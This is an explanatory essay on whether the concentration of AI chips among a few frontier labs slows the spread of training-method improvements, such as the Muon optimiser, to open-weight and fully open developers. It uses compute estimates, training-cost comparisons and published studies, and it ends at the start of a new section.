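# Concentrated frontier training and the spread of software improvements to open-source AI developers

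## The claim, the terms, and who has the compute

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters, or weights. Developers train the model on trillions of words of text, adjusting the weights step by step so that it predicts the text better. They then train it further on worked problems, human preferences and tasks that a computer can check. Training the most capable models takes many thousands of chips running for weeks or months, and only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have that many. These companies sell access to their best models and keep the weights private. Other developers publish weights for anyone to download, and most of them work with far less hardware.

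Models improve when developers use more hardware, and also when they find better methods. A different mix of training data or a new arrangement of the model's layers can give the same capability for less computing. Someone has to find such a method, and someone has to check that it still works in a large model. From this follows an argument about open-source AI, which runs in four steps:

1. A few organisations have the large clusters of chips.
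2. Other developers therefore cannot test new training methods at the size of the largest models.
3. The few organisations therefore find and confirm most of the improvements.
4. Open-source developers therefore get the improvements late, or never.

Each inference in this argument can fail even if the others hold. Small experiments may predict the results of large ones well enough that a developer rarely needs to run a large one. A developer with few chips may find good methods because it has to use them efficiently. A method that only a lab with many chips could confirm may still spread within weeks if the lab publishes it or its staff move to a competitor. The conclusion could also be true because companies keep valuable methods secret, which they would have the same motive to do if chips were evenly spread.

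### Terms

Compute means the computing work used to train, test or run models, and also the chips available to do it. This work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Large training runs take so many that the figures are written using powers of ten. For example, 5.8e24 FLOP means 5.8 times ten to the power of 24.

Comparing companies' fleets of chips requires another unit, because companies use different models of chip. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, uses H100-equivalents in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of the Nvidia H100, a common AI processor. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures use theoretical peak speed,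 and real training reaches only part of it.

Frontier developers are the few organisations that train the most capable models with the largest clusters. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls such labs "compute-rich" and contrasts them with "compute-poor" labs, which have about a tenth as much compute. Experiment compute is the compute a developer uses to try out methods, rather than for final training runs or serving users. At most labs with published figures, it exceeds the compute used for final training runs.

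A software improvement is a change in architecture, training procedure, data or code that gives the same capability for less compute, or more capability for the same compute. Its size has a natural measure, the compute-equivalent gain: the compute that the old method needs to reach a fixed level of performance, divided by the compute that the new method needs. If the old method takes 1e24 FLOP and the new one 2.5e23, then

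compute-equivalent gain = 1e24 ÷ 2.5e23 = 4.

How a software improvement affects competition depends on who has it. Suppose one developer has ten times the compute of another, and a new method makes compute four times as effective. If only the developer with less compute knows the method, the effective gap shrinks from 10 to 2.5. If only the one with more knows it, the gap grows to 40. If both know it, the gap stays at 10, and both train better models. This arithmetic assumes that the gain is the same for small and large training runs, which is not true of scale-dependent improvements. A method that gives a fourfold gain at the frontier may give a much smaller one to a developer with a tenth of the compute.

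Diffusion, the spread of an improvement beyond the developer that had it first, can refer to three things: knowledge of the method, the ability to use it, and the capability it produces. Knowledge spreads when a researcher reads a paper, or hears from a former colleague, about how a lab trains its models to reason. Using the method also takes data, working code, experienced engineers and enough chips, so a university group may understand a published technique but be unable to afford to run it. Capability can spread without the other two. Anyone who downloads a strong model has its capability at once, even if they have no idea how it was made. Distillation, in the broad sense of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also passes on capability without the method. Open developers may therefore gain the capability from an improvement without gaining the ability to use the method behind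 it. The lag that researchers usually report is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it, so it measures only the spread of capability.

### Two kinds of open developer

The phrase "open-source developers" covers groups with very different resources. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, distinguishes open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which also includes the training data and code so that others can replicate, modify or study the model. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) are open-weight developers. Amazon, one of the largest owners of AI chips, has also released weights. Lambert lists EleutherAI, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Hugging Face and Marin as open-source developers. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between the two categories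 because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of their training data.

Whether a developer releases open weights is a poor guide to its wealth. Meta is among the five labs with the most compute, and both OpenAI and Google have published the weights of smaller models while keeping their best ones closed. The Chinese companies are poorer, but they are also commercial labs with investors, customers and private data, and they can publish a model without disclosing how they trained it. Some also attach conditions to the weights. Lambert notes that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model above a revenue threshold of $20 million.

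Fully open groups are mostly non-profits, universities and research communities, and they release much more. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on Ai2's model family of that name, describes the release of the entire "model flow": every stage, checkpoint and data point, with the code that produced them. Researchers need a model with a known training history to tell whether a method caused a gain. Much public research on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) starts from open-weight models whose earlier training data nobody outside the company has seen. Ettinger and colleagues point out that if that data included the test questions, even random rewards can appear to work as well as correct ones.

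*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on a Swiss public model, calls fully open models "increasingly rare" as costs rise and concedes that they trail open-weight models in capability. The argument from concentrated compute applies to both open-weight and fully open developers, but it is much stronger for the fully open ones. A Chinese open-weight company has roughly a tenth of a frontier developer's compute. Ai2 or a university has closer to a thousandth, as the budgets below show.

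### How the world's AI chips are shared out

Nobody publishes a full account of who uses which chips, and the best public estimates come from Epoch AI. The firmest is for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the number of chips from that capacity, using the mix of processors Nvidia sold each year, the power each one draws and a range of possible delays before installation. The result is 1.74 million H100-equivalents. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion and typical rental prices, which gave 1.64 million.

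The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. It rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity, about three quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and capacity added late in the year could explain the difference, but the two figures are hard to reconcile. It is also hard to estimate how much compute Google DeepMind and Meta have for frontier models, because their parent firms also use chips to rank advertisements and videos, and Google rents many of its chips to outside customers.

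Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic's at probably over 1 million, and xAI's at 0.6 to 0.7 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) refined these figures and added estimates for the other two labs.

| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
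|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges overlap so much that the order of the top three is uncertain. The top five developers' combined share of the world total is also uncertain. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some were not yet installed. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. On that basis, the May essay concluded that the top five developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. The September medians add up to 6.1 million, which is 38 per cent of the larger total and 51 per cent of the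 smaller. A share under half is therefore likely, but it depends on chips being installed fairly quickly.

The same essay offers a projection that Epoch AI itself calls naive. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 per cent of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third every year. It would double in about 2.4 years (ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3)) and exceed 80 per cent after five. It could not keep growing at that rate for much longer, because the two companies would then be buying nearly every chip made and could grow only as fast as chip production.

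Figures from later in 2026 suggest that the leaders' compute is still growing faster than the world's total. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, somewhat slower than the tripling in the projection. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, also by Josh You, reports that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If the leaders' compute quadrupled each year while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold, their share would double in about a year and a half. Spending is an imperfect guide to compute, though, because chip rental prices rose by about 30 per cent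 in the first months of 2026, so some of the extra money went to higher prices.

The companies plan to keep expanding their compute. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing also includes plans for its own data centres.

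These numbers support a qualified version of the argument's first step. A few organisations do have the large clusters, but many chips run recommendation systems or serve cloud customers, smaller AI companies, and businesses that run open-weight models. Much of this capacity is for rent. Five American technology companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's count, and all but Meta run large cloud businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all of what they use. Price is the main barrier to a university running a frontier-sized experiment, and it bids against companies that can pay far more. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year.

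The Chinese open-weight companies are constrained both by money and by American export controls, which restrict which chips they can buy. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of all the AI compute shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

### Training runs and spending compared

Comparing individual training runs gives a different view from comparing fleets of chips, because a fleet does many jobs at once. Epoch AI estimates the training compute for individual models and grades its confidence in each estimate.

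| Model (developer) | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | closed | 2.1e25 | likely |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | closed | 5.0e26 | speculative |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | closed | 6.6e25 | speculative |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | open | 4.9e24 | confident |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | closed | 1.5e25 | speculative |
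| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | open | 4.2e24 | likely |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | December 2025 | open | 4.4e24 | likely |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | open | 5.8e24 | likely |

If the speculative figures are right, GPT-5 took about 11 times the compute of Kimi K2.5, and Grok 4 about 86 times. The open models in the table all took between 4e24 and 6e24 FLOP. Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model is about 9.4e26 FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, a closed model that OpenAI released in September 2026. That is about 160 times the figure for Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot has released a newer model in the meantime, so the ratio overstates the gap at any one date. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models.

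Capability does not follow these numbers closely. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one, Kimi K2.5 scores 148, GPT-5 150 and Grok 4 147, and the margins of error overlap. The original GPT-4 scores 126, although OpenAI used more than three times as much compute to train it as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Tuning models to do well on benchmarks may explain part of that difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Moonshot clearly benefited from large software improvements since 2023, whether it found them, copied them or acquired their effects through distillation. The average lag of only four months for open-weight models since January 2026 is consistent with this.

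Epoch AI states that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. According to press reports, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion that year on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. According to their stock market filings, MiniMax spent $142 million and $38 million on the same two categories in the first nine months, and Zhipu spent $183 million and $9 million in the first six. Scaled up to a full year, the two Chinese companies' spending comes to roughly $620 million, and Anthropic's $6.8 billion is about eleven times that.

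For research and training alone, the ratio falls to about seven, because the Chinese companies spent a larger share of their compute there and had fewer customers to serve. This smaller ratio is more relevant because research compute determines who can experiment. But Zhipu and MiniMax can't use each other's chips. Zhipu spent about an eleventh as much as Anthropic on research and training, and MiniMax about a twentieth. Revenue will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined.

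### What fully open projects and universities have

Ai2's Olmo 3 is the best documented of the fully open projects. Ettinger and colleagues had a cluster of 1,024 H100s and took about 56 days to go from the start of training to evaluating the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Training on text took about 47 of those days, and the later stages took about nine. At $2 per chip-hour, the compute cost comes to $2.75 million. This figure covers applying a recipe that Ai2 had already settled on and excludes research that would have lengthened the schedule.

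The total is 1.38 million chip-hours, which OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 could complete in under an hour. This comparison only illustrates relative scale, because OpenAI used only about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, and no company uses its whole fleet for one job. OpenAI had about 1,700 times as many chips as the Olmo 3 cluster.

A run of Olmo's size is still substantial. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six FLOP per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word), which gives Olmo 3 about 1.1e24 FLOP, a fifth of the figure for Kimi K2.5. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million H100-hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, only 1.5 times as many as Ai2 used. Fully open groups therefore have enough compute for a final run of moderate size, perhaps once a year, but not for dozens of trial runs of the same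 size beforehand.

Marin, an open research community with roots at Stanford, depends on donated hardware. Its model card credits Google's TPU Research Cloud with the compute for its 32-billion-parameter model. The chips came in preemptible slices, which Google could take back at any time. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how one researcher kept the run going over a summer, for about 6.4 trillion tokens, while mostly working on other things. The team had to change hardware during training. According to Marin's retrospective, the team reduced one setting to 7,680 so that it would divide evenly among three slices, then restored it when the run moved to a different machine. A developer can finish a model under these conditions, but can hardly plan a series of controlled comparisons at that size.

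Switzerland has gone furthest with public hardware. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre trained the first Apertus models on Alps, which has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips according to *Apertus* (2025). Training the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters, used 4,096 of those chips and about 6 million chip-hours. By the same rule of thumb, it took about 6.3e24 FLOP, slightly more than Kimi K2.5 took. For the 2026 version, Xu and colleagues continued training the existing models. They added about 2 trillion tokens to the 70-billion-parameter model's original 15 trillion, and trained a smaller model with 8 billion parameters on about 4 trillion more.

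Apertus shows why capability can't be inferred from training compute alone. In the comparison by Ettinger and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus solved almost none of the problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students. Olmo 3.1 scored 78 per cent with less than half the parameters and roughly a fifth of the training compute. The Swiss team had other priorities, including coverage of more than a thousand languages and strict respect for website owners who opt out. But the gap in mathematics was probably mainly because Olmo had been trained in long step-by-step reasoning and this version of Apertus had not. Apertus 1.5 added an optional thinking mode, which raised the smaller model's scores in mathematical reasoning by up to 20 points.

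Most countries give their researchers less compute than Alps offers. The newest section of France's Jean Zay supercomputer has 1,456 H100s, which provide up to 12.75 million chip-hours a year for all of French science. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Lucie, a French model with 7 billion parameters, used 574,564 of these hours, about 5 per cent of a year's supply. The section could train nine models like Olmo 3 in a year if no one else used it.

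In 2022, an earlier generation of the same machine trained BLOOM, the first large model that a public research community built in the open. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that training took 1.08 million GPU-hours on 384 Nvidia A100s, the predecessor of the H100. An H100 does roughly three times the work of an A100, so the compute used to train a leading fully open model grew about fourfold in the three years between BLOOM and Olmo 3. OpenAI's fleet grew seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025.

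Groups that start from someone else's weights need far less compute. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that the SEA-LION project used 192 chips for a total of about 76,000 chip-hours to adapt Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model to the languages of South-East Asia. A smaller version based on Google's Gemma needed eight H100s and 1,350 hours, which would cost under $3,000 at Ai2's price. However, these groups depend on the original developer, because they inherit its architecture and training data and can experiment only with changes made after the original training.

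Research on training methods is usually done on an even smaller scale. *LinMix* (2026), a paper on how to choose the proportions of different kinds of text in a training set, is unusual in reporting all the compute its experiments used. The researchers trained thousands of models with 30 to 100 million parameters each, and used the results to predict good mixtures for models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. The reported experiments took about 34,000 chip-hours, and preliminary work and failed jobs brought the total to 51,000, or roughly $100,000 at $2 an hour, a substantial sum for an academic group. The largest model in the study took about 1.9e21 FLOP to train, one three-thousandth of the compute for Kimi K2.5 and less than one thirty-thousandth of the estimate for GPT-5.

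## What it costs to test a new training method

A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, or may break it. Developers therefore test new methods in increasingly expensive steps. A researcher first codes the idea and tries it on small models, often with about a hundred million parameters, to see whether it is worth pursuing. The team then trains a series of larger models (a scaling ladder) with both the old method and the new one to see whether the gain persists as compute grows. Finally, someone has to risk using the method in a full-size run, at a scale where it is untested.

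### How far 8, 100 and 1,000 chips reach

An H100 can perform at most about 1e15 16-bit operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, a good rate for a large job, it completes about 1e21 FLOP in a month. Ai2's cluster ran at about two thirds of this rate for Olmo 3, so the table below is slightly optimistic. The table assumes six FLOP per parameter per token. For mixture-of-experts models, it counts only the active parameters, which are those used for each token.

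| Chips | FLOP in a month | What fits into a month | Where the group must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8e21 | About two dozen runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 39 billion tokens | Low on the ladder, at one or two billion parameters |
| 100 | 1e23 | One run with 2.2 billion active parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens | Higher on the ladder, before any full-size run |
| 1,000 | 1e24 | A third of the run behind Moonshot's original Kimi K2 | After one full-size run, with no second run for comparison |

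A group with 1,000 chips needs three to six months to train a model with a new method at the size of the Chinese open-weight companies' models. That run shows whether the model trained well, but the group would need a second run with the old method to measure how much the new one contributed. A run of GPT-5's estimated size would occupy the same chips for more than five years.

Memory is another limit. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on its trillion-parameter model, the weights and gradients alone take about 6 terabytes, and Moonshot spread them over groups of 256 chips. A developer with 100 chips could not have run even a short test in that configuration.

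The size of a full-scale training run depends on the developer. One per cent of OpenAI's estimated chip fleet at the end of 2025 could repeat the Kimi K2 run in about five days, so the run that produced Moonshot's flagship model would be an intermediate-scale test for OpenAI. But a failed full-scale run would cost OpenAI more. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of Kimi K2's size costs about $4 million and one of GPT-5's estimated size about $90 million. Epoch AI suggests that this makes frontier developers stick to proven methods, while developers with less compute have more reason to risk trying methods that could save a lot of it.

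### Experiments cost more than final runs

Epoch AI says the labs spend heavily on experiments partly because researchers need large runs to check that an algorithm scales. Even MiniMax and Zhipu, with far less compute, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

A training run as large as the estimate for Zhipu's GLM-4.7 would cost roughly $6 million to $9 million at $2 per chip-hour, depending on how efficiently it used the chips. Even if Zhipu paid $4 per chip-hour and made several such runs, most of the $183 million it spent on research and training compute in the first half of 2025 would have gone to other work.

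Epoch AI infers that companies that copy frontier methods still have to pay for experiments. That is plausible, since a team that reads about a method still has to make it work with its own data, architecture and chips. But MiniMax and Zhipu also look for methods of their own, and their spending totals don't separate this work from copying. A fully open group with a single cluster has to use it for both experiments and final runs, so each week of experiments delays the next model by a week.

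### What 36 published innovations cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best evidence that discovering new training methods does not require a frontier cluster. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier versions. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP of all the training runs in the original paper and recorded the combined peak speed of the chips.

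Some of the most important innovations required very little compute. The Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, took about 4e19 FLOP on one machine with eight Nvidia P100s. Eight H100s could repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper in under four hours. AdamW, for years the standard algorithm for updating a model's weights, took about 1.8e19 FLOP.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible FLOP. Most of these are faster ways of computing the same mathematical result, so a few training steps are enough to test them. But several coordinate large clusters, and researchers can test those only on many chips. The experiments for PTD-P, a scheme for splitting a model across a cluster, used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s. Renting that many for a day would cost about $23,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so a small group could afford a short test if a cloud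 company would rent it that many chips at once.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. About half fit within the total FLOP used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half could have been developed on no more than eight H100s. The second estimate is uncertain because Barnett's table gives a hardware figure for only 23 innovations, of which 14 fit within eight H100s. Nearly all of the 13 without a hardware figure used more FLOP than GPT-2's training did. A small group of developers would face both limits, and only about 13 of the 36 innovations clearly satisfy both.

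The innovations that took little compute to develop are mostly old. Among those that needed more than negligible compute, the FLOP used in development grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the computing power of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain little of the growth. Of the eight innovations from 2024, five took more than 1e23 FLOP. Each would occupy eight H100s for one to four years, or 100 H100s for one to four months.

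If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Among innovations that use a non-negligible amount of compute, the median will take 1e24 FLOP, which a cluster like Ai2's could do in a month. Developers used 10 to 100 times as much compute to train frontier models in 2025. The extrapolation describes how much compute researchers will use, which may be more than they need, since people with more chips run larger experiments. Barnett expects that researchers with fewer chips would stop unpromising runs earlier and choose ideas that take less compute to test.

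Other limits of the study point towards higher costs. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, so failed attempts are missing. LinMix, the data-mixture project, did report them, and its preliminary work and failed jobs added 50% to the total for its published experiments. The ratio of unpublished to published work is probably much higher at a company that pursues many ideas and publishes only the few that work. The count also leaves out the earlier research each paper built on, methods that closed labs never published, and everything that happens after pre-training.

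Barnett's figures mostly measure the compute used to discover a method. Their most important omission is the compute used later to validate it at scale, which is far greater. The Transformer's inventors used 4e19 FLOP, while OpenAI used about 500,000 times as much to train GPT-4, and a long series of models trained with increasing amounts of compute came between the two. A small group can therefore originate an important method even if only a larger developer can prove that it works in a very large model.

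### Muon, from a speed contest to a trillion parameters

Different people can discover a training method and prove that it works, as happened with Muon. Muon is an optimiser, the algorithm that sets how a model's weights change after each batch of training data. Keller Jordan and others developed it in 2024 in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest was based on code by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. The Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) reports that the contest record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.23 minutes, through Muon and many other changes.

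AdamW adjusts each weight separately, while Muon treats each matrix of weights as a whole. The algorithm keeps a running sum M of recent gradients, which indicate how to change the weights to reduce the model's error. Any such matrix can be written as

M = UΣVᵀ,

where the numbers on the diagonal of Σ, the singular values, measure how strongly the update pushes in each direction. Usually a few directions dominate. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength. Computing this exactly is slow, so the algorithm approximates it by repeating the step

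X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

about five times, with constants a, b and c that push every singular value towards 1.

The early evidence for Muon took little compute to produce. According to PyTorch, Muon made contest training 35 per cent faster than AdamW, and brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model to the level of GPT-2 XL about 25 per cent faster. The larger test took about ten hours on one machine with eight H100s. Nobody knew whether the gain would hold for models with tens of billions of parameters, or how to split the calculation across a large cluster.

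Moonshot took up both problems in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers found that Muon's advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more text. Some weights kept growing until the low-precision number format could no longer represent them accurately. To fix this, they added weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In a test of an 800-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the original Muon learned faster at first, but the version with weight decay ended with a lower error than both the original and AdamW.

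Muon's update size also needed correcting. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the root-mean-square size of a Muon update is √(1/max(A, B)), so larger matrices get smaller steps. Liu and colleagues multiplied each update by 0.2 × √max(A, B), which makes the size 0.2 for every matrix. AdamW's updates are about that size, so researchers could use Muon with settings they had already tuned for AdamW.

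With both changes in place, Liu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Muon matched AdamW with about 52 per cent of the FLOP, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9. The ten runs took about 1.4e21 FLOP in total, or five days on eight H100s, not counting the search for good AdamW settings.

They then trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. They compared its checkpoint at 1.2 trillion tokens with a matching model trained with AdamW on the same number of tokens. Moonlight was clearly better at code (37.2 against 29.3 on the HumanEval test) and somewhat better at mathematics. The two were almost equal on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the AdamW model scored higher on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. Training each model to that point took about 1.6e22 FLOP, which would take eight chips two months or 100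 chips five days.

The next problem appeared at a larger scale. An attention layer scores how relevant each token is to each other token. When Moonshot used Muon to train a model with 53 billion parameters, the largest scores quickly passed 1,000. Scores that high usually cause sudden jumps in the error and occasionally ruin a run. After an update, Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, adjusts any attention head (one of the parallel units in the layer) whose largest score S exceeds a threshold τ. In its basic form, it multiplies each of the two sets of weights that produce the score by √(τ/S), which brings the score back to τ.

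Moonshot first checked that this clipping did no harm to a model with 3 billion parameters, then trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single jump in the error. About 13 per cent of attention heads reached the threshold of 100 during the first 70,000 steps, and none did after that. A group with eight chips could have tested the clipping but might never have seen the problem it fixes. *Kimi K2* describes no AdamW model of the same size, so it shows that Muon was stable with a trillion parameters but not how much compute it saved at that scale.

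Large clusters raised engineering problems too. In theory Muon adds about 0.5 per cent to the arithmetic of a run like Llama 3 405B. *Dion* (2025) points out that this estimate assumes no two chips repeat the same work, whereas Moonshot's published code made many chips do so. By 2026 engineers had largely fixed this problem. When NVIDIA tested Kimi K2 training on 256 GB300 chips, Muon used about 5 per cent of the arithmetic, and training was only about 2 per cent slower per step than with AdamW.

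Other developers have since adopted Muon, including Zhipu for the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 and, according to the Simons Foundation, DeepSeek. They can't always use Moonshot's fixes unchanged. The Motif 3 model uses a different kind of attention, in which several heads share one set of key weights. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that in preliminary tests a version of QK-Clip shrank those shared weights faster than training could restore them, until they fell towards zero. Motif 3's developers therefore still needed their own experiments to use the published method.

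Independent tests have produced different estimates of Muon's advantage. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* compares ten optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. According to Feedbagel's summary, *Systematic Evaluation of Deep Learning Optimizers Reveals Limited Speedup Over AdamW*, careful tuning of every optimiser reduced the claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times. The measured advantage fell as models grew, to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Moonshot's gain of 1.9 times came from models of about the same size, so the difference cannot be due to size and probably comes from tuning, data and architecture.

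In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia tested Muon at a much larger scale, on a model with 72 billion parameters trained with about 5e22 FLOP. Muon still reached a lower training error than AdamW, even with twice as much text in each batch. Benchmark results were mixed. The average coding score rose from 59.0 to 63.5, but the average mathematics score fell from 84.0 to 80.8. Muon's advantage was clearest with very large batches, which developers need to make full use of a large cluster, so a developer with few chips has less to gain from it.

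These tests make it very likely that Muon helps at the sizes open-weight companies train. A twofold saving at those sizes is still unproven, and nobody has published a controlled comparison near 1e24 FLOP.

### How small groups economise

The most common way to save compute is to extrapolate. Researchers train several small models, fit a curve that relates error to compute, and extend it to larger amounts of compute. Moonshot used small runs to decide how many experts Kimi K2 should have. Models with 8 experts for each active one needed 1.69 times as much compute to reach the same error as models with 48, so Moonshot used the 48-to-1 ratio in the full model.

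Extending a curve a long way is risky, as Moonshot's own Muon results show. With C for compute, the fitted errors were

Muon: 2.506 × C^(−0.052)
AdamW: 2.608 × C^(−0.054).

AdamW's error falls slightly faster as compute increases, so Muon's advantage shrinks. The share of AdamW's compute that Muon needs grows by a factor of about 1.09 with every tenfold increase in compute. Kimi K2 took about 8,500 times as much compute as the largest model on the ladder, and at that scale the share would rise from 52 per cent to about 74 per cent. But the published exponents are rounded to three decimal places, and that rounding alone would allow anything from 62 to 88 per cent. The compute-equivalent gain for Kimi K2 could therefore be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.6, and the small runs are not enough to narrow that range.

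A smooth curve also doesn't predict sudden failures. Khona and colleagues found one in SOAP, another optimiser that works on whole matrices. Its standard code saves time by basing some calculations on slightly outdated gradients. In a model with 621 million parameters, this made the error oscillate for a while before training recovered. At 8 billion parameters, the same fault made training diverge. Rankings can also change with the amount of data. Muon led the benchmark of ten optimisers when models were trained on relatively little text for their size, but SOAP and another method, Kron, overtook it at high ratios of data to parameters, according to arxiviq's summary, also titled *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*.

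Developers can also save compute by tuning settings on a small model and transferring them to a large one. The most important setting is usually the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and its best value normally changes as models get wider. A technique called muP rescales the starting weights and learning rates so that the best value stays nearly the same. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), from the company Essential AI, combines muP with a "telescoping" procedure that corrects for muP's errors using a modest amount of extra compute.

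Khona and colleagues used simple rules to adjust the learning rate for other changes. When the batch size changed from B to B′, they multiplied the learning rate by √(B′/B) to keep the random variation in the updates about constant. They used Moonshot's method of matching update sizes to carry learning rates from one optimiser to another. They did not systematically tune epsilon, a small constant in each optimiser that other researchers have found can affect stability and the transfer of settings across model sizes.

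Researchers can also try to reproduce the problems of large models in small ones by raising the learning rate. *Musec* (2026) describes such tests on versions of the contest model, in which training with Muon and QK-Clip oscillated throughout at a high learning rate. This suggests that clipping alone does not remove every source of instability. But a small model at a high learning rate may not behave like a large one, and Kimi K2 trained smoothly with the same combination.

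Finally, small groups can share the work. In the speed contest, every record comes with its code and logs, so the next entrant starts from the best known recipe. This also protects against badly tuned baselines, a common flaw in optimiser research. If AdamW with better settings could beat Muon, someone could take the record by switching back. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how several people's contributions added up to that drop. One was Polar Express, a more accurate way to compute Muon's central step that mathematicians at the Flatiron Institute and New York University had developed. Khona and colleagues later used it in their much larger runs.

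AI agents now do some of this searching. Prime Intellect had agents work on the contest and released the logs of about 10,000 runs. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to produce new ideas and needed records set by humans to keep improving.

A shared record still covers only a small model and a short run. In the original small tests of Muon, a variant called Nesterov momentum helped in every case, and it became the default in the public code. Khona and colleagues found that it didn't improve their multi-billion-parameter models, so they left it out.

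## Improvements that are worth more to those with more compute

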